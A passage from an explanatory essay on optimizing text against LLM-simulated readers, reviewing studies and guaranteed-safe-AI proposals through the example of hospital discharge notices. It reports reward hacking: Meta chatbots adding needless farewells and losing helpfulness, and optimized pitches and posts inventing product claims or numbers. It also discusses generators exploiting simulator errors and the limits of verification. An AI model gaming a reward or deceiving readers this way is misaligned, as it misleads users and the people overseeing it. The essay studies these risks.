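The effect on learning was much smaller. Participants answered questions about 20 topics before and after reading, which gave 640 pairs of scores. The main measure was normalized gain, the share of the possible improvement that a reader achieves. Someone who goes from 40% to 85% has gained 45 of a possible 60 points, a normalized gain of 0.75.

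| | Competing generator | Fine-tuned generator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before reading | 41.0% | 42.4% | +1.4 points |
| Correct after reading | 85.5% | 88.1% | +2.6 points |
| Raw gain | 44.6 points | 45.7 points | +1.1 points |
| Normalized gain, people | 0.719 | 0.777 | +0.058 |
| Normalized gain, simulator | 0.330 | 0.378 | +0.048 |

The difference in normalized gain was statistically significant (p = 0.048), but the difference in raw gain was not (p = 0.695). About half of the advantage after reading was there before anyone had read an article. Normalized gain is also sensitive to readers who start with high scores. On a six-question quiz, going from five correct answers to six counts as 1, and dropping from five to four counts as −1. An analysis that accounted for differences between participants and topics supported the normalized result more strongly (p = 0.015),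 but again found no significant difference in raw gain.

The simulator predicted the difference between the generators well but greatly underestimated how much readers would improve. It predicted that they would achieve about 0.38 of the possible improvement with the new articles, and they achieved 0.78. A pass mark of 0.5 on the simulated score would have rejected articles that taught readers a great deal. The simulator's predictions for individual topics were also only weakly related to people's results, so it would have been a poor guide to which article needed rewriting.

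The experiment can't show that the filter caused the improvement with people. The competing generator had not been fine-tuned on the unfiltered articles, so fine-tuning alone might explain the result. The researchers did compare generators trained on filtered and unfiltered articles, but only using the simulator, where filtering raised the average gain from 0.149 to 0.168. It would have been fairer to have people read articles from both of those generators.

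El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimized sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote two pitches for each product, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different personas, who each chose one. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama model once on the pitches that most customers chose, so the selection for each product was only a best-of-two. They also trained it to predict the customers' comments.

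In 55.9% of comparisons, simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch to the original model's. El and Zou then showed people pairs of pitches for 49 products and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The simulated win rate was within 0.3 points of the human one.

That agreement is partly luck. The human result would have a margin of error of about 3 points even if all 925 choices were independent, but they came from 38 people, with about 19 judging each product. The preference for the trained model would still be statistically significant if choices about the same product had a correlation of 0.1, but not if the correlation were 0.2. The evidence that people preferred the new pitches is therefore reasonable but weaker than the published p-value of 0.00016 suggests.

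The researchers also asked GPT-4o to flag pitches that misrepresented the product. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as made of soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The share of flagged pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a relative increase of 14% but only about three more pitches in 1,024. The researchers ran the check three times, and the models had identical rates in two of those runs. The rise in deceptive claims is therefore very uncertain for the model that people tested.

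Other models in the study showed larger changes. After a Qwen model was trained to win likes from simulated users, the share of its social media posts containing numbers that were not in the source article rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The Llama model's rate on the same task fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. No people judged those posts, so the study doesn't show whether real readers would have rewarded the invented numbers.

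### Hearts and clicks in live products

Meta has tested optimized text on far more people. Its classifier for heart reactions had predicted the live results of ten chatbot versions with a correlation of 0.95, but none of those versions had been trained to score well on it. Han and colleagues then trained two chatbots using the classifier's score, weighted at 0.1 in one and 0.3 in the other, along with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. The training repeatedly generated four replies, kept the best and updated the model. The researchers randomly assigned users to one of these or to a third chatbot trained without the classifier.

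Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and by 28% with the higher one. The baseline rate was about 0.1%, so these increases amount to roughly 97 and 280 extra hearts per million replies. Each chatbot answered at least a million prompts, and the analysis treated every prompt as independent, although some users give hearts far more often than others. If that raised the variance by more than about 17%, the smaller increase would no longer be statistically significant. The larger one would still be significant even if the variance rose eightfold.

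Both results went in the same direction as the classifier's scores, so the classifier kept some of its usefulness under optimization. But the optimized chatbots also picked up the unnecessary farewells described earlier. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% at baseline to 2.0% with the lower weight and 2.8% with the higher one, and both chatbots asked about half as many follow-up questions. The researchers saw repeated farewells only with the higher weight and describe the other chatbot as free of visible reward hacking, even though its farewells had nearly tripled.

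The farewells probably explain little of the 28% rise in hearts. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. If that still held, the additional farewells in the more heavily optimized chatbot would have raised the total by only about 2%. Han and colleagues point to a more cheerful tone, and the largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

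*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta's advertising team trained a tool that suggests variations of an advertiser's text. The team trained a reward model on about 7 million pairs of past ads that differed only in wording, with the more-clicked version marked as better. They then used reinforcement learning to train a Llama model with 7 billion parameters to write text that the reward model scored highly.

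The reward model picked the more-clicked ad in only about 57% of new pairs, but the labels were noisy. If one ad has a true click rate of 3.0% and another has 3.3%, and Facebook shows each 2,000 times (the minimum for inclusion in the data), the worse ad would get more clicks about 29% of the time. A model could therefore pick the ad with the higher true click rate in considerably more than 57% of pairs.

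During training, the score kept rising, but after a while the text became repetitive or irrelevant. To choose which version to release, the team therefore monitored a second reward model, trained on a different part of the data, and asked people to compare a small number of texts.

For ten weeks in 2024, 34,849 American advertisers received suggestions either from this model or from one trained only to imitate good examples. The click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click) was 6.7% higher with the optimized model, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

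Advertisers with the optimized model also created 18.5% more variations of their ads. Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing variations more often, so some of the extra clicks could have come from having more variations to choose from. Advertisers also chose which suggestions to publish, and would have filtered out some of the worst text. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of the whole tool and did not separately measure the quality of the sentences the model wrote.

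### What could explain the successes

The table lists the two kinds of training in the first study separately because their results differed.

| Study | Search pressure | Human data behind the simulator | Result with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues, role-play | Reinforcement learning, about 100,000 conversations | None | 50.6% preferred it to the untrained assistant |
| Suh and colleagues, fine-tuned user | Reinforcement learning, about 100,000 conversations | 270,000 conversations | 58.1% preferred it to the untrained assistant |
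| Soós and colleagues | One filter on the training articles | Quiz answers from 30 students | 87% preferred it; normalized gain up 0.058 |
| El and Zou | Best of two, then one round of fine-tuning | None | 56.2% preferred it |
| Han and colleagues | Repeated best-of-four, at two weights | A million replies, with or without hearts | Hearts up 9.7% and 28% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, with the version chosen to avoid overoptimization | 7 million pairs of ads | Clicks up 6.7% |

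The sales pitches may have worked because selection was light. GPT-4o-mini was given only a persona prompt, which made it as basic a simulation as the role-played users that failed to improve an assistant. But it chose between just two pitches and influenced a single round of training, so the pitches had little chance to become strange. Light selection can't explain all the successes, though. The assistant trained with a fine-tuned user went through the same heavy training as the one that failed, and people preferred it.

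Real readers didn't respond worse as the simulated reader's score rose in any of these tests. Their response stayed roughly flat for the role-play-trained assistant and improved in the others. The advertising team saw its text deteriorate with further optimization, but the live test used text from before that point. So a hospital can't learn from these studies how much optimization it takes before readers respond worse than they did at the start.

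Human data is the best-supported explanation where training is heavy, because Suh and colleagues kept the assistant, the judges and the training method the same. Their other experiments support this explanation, using WildBench, a set of real user requests, and different LLM judges to score the replies. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulated users of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters beat the untrained assistant 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of the time, respectively. Replacing the best role-played user with newer and larger models brought no significant improvement. Personas and real first messages helped, but not enough to match the fine-tuned user. People did not test any of these additional assistants.

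Fine-tuned simulators did poorly in Zhou and colleagues' comparison on tau-bench, but a more recent result from the same tasks is favorable. *OdysSim* (2026) reports that its 8-billion-parameter simulator, built to imitate human behavior, reacted to the agent more like real customers than any other simulator tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were among the least humanlike in their behavior. This is evidence that the *OdysSim* simulator resembles people, but it doesn't show that training an agent with it produces better results.

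Even a fine-tuned simulator may become less realistic as training changes the assistant. Suh and colleagues suggest retraining the simulator, starting each simulated conversation from a real one, and simulating only a few turns.

A narrow response is also easier to predict. The sales, heart and click simulators only had to estimate one choice or reaction, while a simulated user in a conversation has to write several believable messages, each of which affects what comes next. When the fine-tuned user tested the assistants, the gap between two of them widened as conversations got longer. On WildBench, the advantage of training with that user was largest for creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points. It was not statistically significant for mathematics or programming, where success depends less on how a user reacts.

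These explanations overlap too much to separate. The two Meta projects had a narrow response and plenty of human data, and the sales study had a narrow response and light selection. A more informative experiment would optimize the same notices lightly and heavily against both a prompted and a fine-tuned simulator, and ask patients to read the results of all four combinations. Until then, a hospital with only a prompted simulator has better evidence for using it to choose between a few drafts than for using it to train a generator.

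### When readers respond as predicted but the purpose is missed

The heart reactions are the clearest case. Meta wanted satisfied users, and among people using ordinary chatbots, a 10-point increase in a new user's share of hearts was correlated with 8% higher odds of returning in the second week. People did give more hearts to the optimized chatbots, as the classifier predicted, but the reported results don't include whether they also came back more often. The optimized chatbots were probably less useful, since the helpfulness reward model's scores fell by 4% with the lower weight and by 16% with the higher one.

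The sales pitches may be another case. Shoppers chose more of the optimized pitches, but the survey didn't give them the original product description, so they couldn't have known that a claim about silicone had no basis, and asking more shoppers would not have helped. A hospital faces the same problem if a notice states the wrong dose in very clear language, because patients will rate it highly. A pharmacist has to check the notices against the prescriptions, separately from any reader test.

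The effect of the ads on sales is unknown. Jiang and colleagues say that advertisers ultimately want purchases, but that purchases are too rare to give a reliable signal, so the study used clicks instead. More clicks could mean more sales, or only more people who click out of curiosity and leave.

The test of the news articles came closest to measuring whether the text served its purpose, because the researchers measured learning as well as preference. The 87% preference alone would have made the new generator look far better for readers than the raw learning gain of 1.1 points suggests. Preference and learning can differ because most readers who explained their choice cited accuracy, which they could judge by comparing the article with the abstract.

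People did not even prefer the role-play-trained assistant's replies, which some participants found stiff and full of bullet points.

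## What a passed check can guarantee

A simulator and a test on patients both give a hospital evidence about its notices. Some researchers want AI systems to provide a proof that an output is safe, or a reliable upper limit on the chance that it is not. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a design with three parts. The world model describes mathematically what would happen after each possible output. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is a program that uses the world model to check an output against the specification, and produces a proof or a probability bound that other people can inspect. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains that the AI's output reaches the world only if it passes this check.

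For a discharge notice, the specification might be that at least 80% of patients can name the tablet they should stop taking. Whether a notice meets it depends on the patients, so the world model has to include them, and a reader simulator could be the part that does. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide. They put a trained black-box simulator at level 1, just above having no world model, and causal models that experts have fully audited at level 3. They doubt that a model of human behavior can be both highly accurate and easy for people to understand.

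Any proof would apply only to the simulated patients. If the simulator predicts that 95% of patients will name the right tablet, and its predictions are never more than 15 points too high, then at least 80% of real patients will name it. The hospital can get the prediction for any finished notice by running the simulator. The 15-point limit is much harder to establish, because it has to hold for every notice the generator might produce.

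### Tested drafts and all possible drafts

If the hospital could measure the simulator's error exactly on 10,000 randomly chosen drafts and found none overrated by more than 15 points, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 of the generator's drafts are overrated by more than that. This is reassuring if each patient gets the first draft generated. But if the true rate is 3 in 10,000, a search through 1,000 drafts has about a 26% chance of including at least one such draft, and its inflated score makes it likely to be selected. Reinforcement learning could make the generator write such drafts most of the time.

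An average error is even less informative, because a few very large errors barely change it. Yu (2026) surveys 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and likewise concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe to use.

A proof about every possible text doesn't depend on which drafts the hospital sampled. Dalrymple describes this advantage in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with his funder, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). He argues that a proof checker is much harder for an AI to trick than a set of tests, because the AI has to prove its code correct in all cases.

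If the hospital proved that its simulated patient understands every notice the generator can write, no search could find a notice that confuses the simulated patient. But a search could still find one that confuses real patients, and the hospital couldn't detect this from the proof.

### A certificate for the chosen draft

Afrin and Shihab offer a certificate for the draft a search selects, based on a sample of ordinary drafts. It bounds how much more a simulator, or a panel of simulators, overrates the selected draft than it overrates an average draft for the same patient. If the panel overrates every draft by 15 points, the bound doesn't include those 15 points.

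The hospital first fixes the panel and a scale, here from 0 to 1. Its generator then writes two drafts for each of m patients. As in the two-reference method described earlier, the hospital measures the panel's error on each draft against each reference. Here it also subtracts the second draft's error from the first's, separately for each reference. It multiplies the two differences and halves the product. If the panel overrates one draft by 0.2 and scores the other correctly, and both references are accurate, the result is 0.2 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.02. The average over all m patients estimates the variance of the panel's error among drafts for the same patient.

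Because m is limited, the hospital adds a safety margin of

4 × √(log 40 / 2m),

which gives 97.5% confidence that the true variance is no higher than the total, v. With n drafts in the search, the excess overstatement of the winner is then at most

√(2v × log 40n) + ⅔ × log 40n.

The two steps hold jointly with 95% confidence. The winner is also worse than the best draft in the search by at most twice a slightly larger version of this limit.

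The result holds only if the scores stay within the range the hospital declared in advance. The certification drafts must also be separate from those used to build the panel and those in the search, but come from the same generator. The references' errors must average zero and be unrelated to the panel's errors and to each other. Even then, the 95% applies to a new patient drawn at random from the group the hospital certified, so the limit could fail regularly for one kind of patient in that group.

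Afrin and Shihab tried the certificate on 80 mathematics problems, using the known correct answer as one reference and a reward model as the other. The estimated variance was typically about 0.017, but the margin was 0.61. In all 855 combinations of panel, scoring rule and number of drafts, the limit came out at 2, which is the largest the excess can be on this scale, so the certificate was valid but useless.

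The margin shrinks with the square root of m, so reducing it from 0.61 to 0.017 takes about 1,300 times as many pairs, or roughly 100,000. If a hospital used one patient's answer for each reference and draft, it would need 400,000 answers. Testing one finished notice on 400 new patients could measure the response to within about 5 points, however the hospital arrived at that notice. A certificate would be worth obtaining only for a hospital that sends out too many different notices to test each one.

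Even 100,000 pairs would not be enough for a search of 32 drafts, because the formula's second term alone is 4.8, well above the maximum of 2, whatever the variance. Afrin and Shihab derive a tighter formula, but with a variance of 0.017 it still gives about 2.9. Rare, very large errors can occur even when the variance is small. A panel that scores nearly every draft correctly but overrates one in 58 by the full length of the scale has a variance of only 0.017, and a search of 32 drafts would include at least one overrated draft about 43% of the time. To get a useful limit, the hospital would need separate evidence that such errors don't occur.

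Training the generator breaks the condition that the certified and searched drafts come from the same source. Afrin and Shihab extend a related bound to searches in which each new draft depends on earlier scores, but only if the panel's errors still average zero and stay light-tailed given everything that came before. They warn that repeated training can violate this condition by moving the generator toward text that the panel scores inaccurately. If one of the references is a model, its errors may also become related to the panel's errors on the new text. The hospital would need new certification data for each version of the generator. If it also used the old data to retrain the panel, those data would no longer be separate from the panel's training data.

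### Models that keep several hypotheses

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could list possible behaviors for each person, without assigning them probabilities, and that the verifier could check the output against every one. Guaranteeing safety would then not require a simulator that is always right. For "Hold your metformin until Friday's blood test", the set would include a patient who stops the tablets and one who keeps taking them, so the notice would fail. "Do not take your metformin" would pass. However, if the set includes a patient who misreads every sentence, no notice passes, so someone still has to decide which misreadings are plausible.

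In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use data to make that decision. Their model keeps many hypotheses and adjusts the weight of each as observations come in. It judges a risk using the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible.

Suppose the hospital thinks there is an 80% chance that 5% of patients misread "hold" and a 20% chance that 60% do. The expected misreading rate is 16%, so the notice would pass if the hospital accepted rates up to 20%. The cautious method uses the higher rate, 60%, and rejects the notice.

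A hypothesis stays in the plausible set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every hypothesis with a higher weight. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true hypothesis's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis stays in the set at all times. While it is in the set, the cautious estimate is never below the true risk. Unlike the certificate, this result doesn't require the data to come from a fixed source, so in principle it could still hold while training changes the generator.

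But the true hypothesis has to be among those the model started with. If the hospital took all its hypotheses from language models that read "hold" as a doctor would, the cautious estimate would be as wrong as the others. A large collection is more likely to include the truth, but it gives each hypothesis less starting weight, so α has to be smaller and more pessimistic hypotheses stay in the set.

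Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simple game. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions, and the game ended in an explosion if the reward was too high. The agent started with 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally likely, so a 95% guarantee would require an α below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the method prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action, and the agent got little reward. With a large α, the method usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. For values in between, it did about as well as averaging over the possible rules. A method strict enough to give a guarantee could likewise reject nearly all of a hospital's notices.

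The method also can't determine whether the hospital recorded the right thing. As long as the records are accurate, the data fit two hypotheses equally well, "this notice causes harm" and "the hospital will record harm from this notice". If patients who say they understand a notice start taking the wrong tablets at home, only the first hypothesis predicts the harm. A cautious model can keep both hypotheses if it starts with both, but someone has to include the first one.

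In practice, a neural network would have to estimate the weights and search for the pessimistic hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues say it is an open problem to ensure that the AI proposing the actions has not learned to find loopholes in this estimate. A generator could exploit errors in a cautious simulator just as it could in an ordinary one.

### Restricting what the generator can write

A hospital can get a guarantee more easily if it gives the generator fewer choices. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes an AI that can only select from a limited set of answers that people know or strongly suspect to be safe. The paper meant this as a defense against an AI that tries to manipulate its readers, but it also protects against simulator errors.

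Suppose staff write 20 ways to tell a patient to pause a tablet, and test each on 1,000 patients. With 95% confidence, none of the 20 measured percentages is too high by more than

√(log(20 / 0.05) / 2,000),

or about 5.5 points. Because this limit covers all 20 wordings at once, it also covers whichever one the generator picks, however hard it searches or however long it trains. The test takes 20,000 answers, a twentieth of what the certificate would need, and the guarantee doesn't depend on the simulator at all.

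The guarantee depends on future patients resembling those in the test, and it covers only the wordings those patients saw. Ten instructions with 20 possible wordings each can produce about 10 trillion different notices, and two sentences that are clear separately may be confusing together. The hospital could test a few complete templates instead, but the notices would then fit individual patients less well.

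Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend specifications that an output can satisfy completely, which removes the pressure to keep optimizing. The hospital could set a threshold and choose at random among the notices that pass, instead of taking the one with the highest score. This would avoid the decline that Wachi and colleagues found when a system ranked the texts that had passed a filter. It wouldn't make a notice that passed wrongly safer.

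### Whether a proof can cover people

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a developer of a popular software-testing library, argues that the three-part design only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality. The speaker adds that even a small language model is far too large for current verification tools. If so, a hospital could not yet prove much even about its simulated patient, beyond what it learns by running the simulation on one notice at a time.

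*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers used formal verification to rule out certain software faults but had no proof that it would land safely. According to the essay, text is even harder to model than physical systems, because a chatbot's answer might end up in a speech or on social media, so nobody building the world model could know whose minds to include.

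That objection is weaker for discharge notices, because the hospital knows who will read them and can ask those readers what they understood. A commenter on the essay also objects that it argues against much broader claims than Dalrymple and colleagues make, and points to their narrower examples, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. But those examples are all machines, so they don't show that anyone can prove something similar about readers.

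More recent work has not closed this gap. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifiable world models as a research goal but describes them as challenging to build.

 

*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a certifiable AI system needs models of the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one, and that these models can't be neural networks. That would rule out every simulator based on a language model. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves limits on the actions an AI agent can take, but doesn't cover whether its text is truthful or manipulative. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) points out that some social situations have no single correct model to check a world model against. The hospital is better off here too, since it can compare predictions with patients' answers.

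ARIA's own program has moved toward systems that are easier to specify. Ammann's May 2026 program thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, makes cybersecurity the initial focus, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page reports that the agency dropped a planned funding call for AI that controls physical systems. Both cite rapid AI progress, and Ammann adds that international agreement on this kind of check has become less likely. Neither gives the difficulty of modeling people as a reason. Ammann also writes that as verification expands, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully. Critics and defenders therefore largely agree that these are the weakest part of a guarantee, which for a simulated patient means the assumed limit on the simulation's error.

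Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good argument for writing the assumptions down. A hospital that releases notices because they passed the check is already assuming that the simulator's error is small. Staff who had to write "the simulator overrates no notice by more than 15 points" might realize that nobody had tested this.

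They also argue that a guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. If the model has at most a 2% chance of being wrong at each of ten steps, a plan shown to be safe in the model has at least a 0.98^10, or about 82%, chance of being safe in reality. But the 2% has to hold for the steps the AI chooses. If the AI is rewarded for finding steps where the model is wrong, an error rate measured on ordinary steps will be too low.

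They also reply that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That may be true of such plans, but a generator can exploit a simulator without an accurate model of patients. Best-of-n can do it just by drawing more drafts.

Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system in use and switching to a safe backup if the world model's predictions start to fail. A hospital could phone a random sample of patients every week, compare their answers with the simulator's predictions, and return to its old template if the gap exceeds the assumed limit. This would reveal errors that the proof didn't cover, but only after some patients had received the notices.
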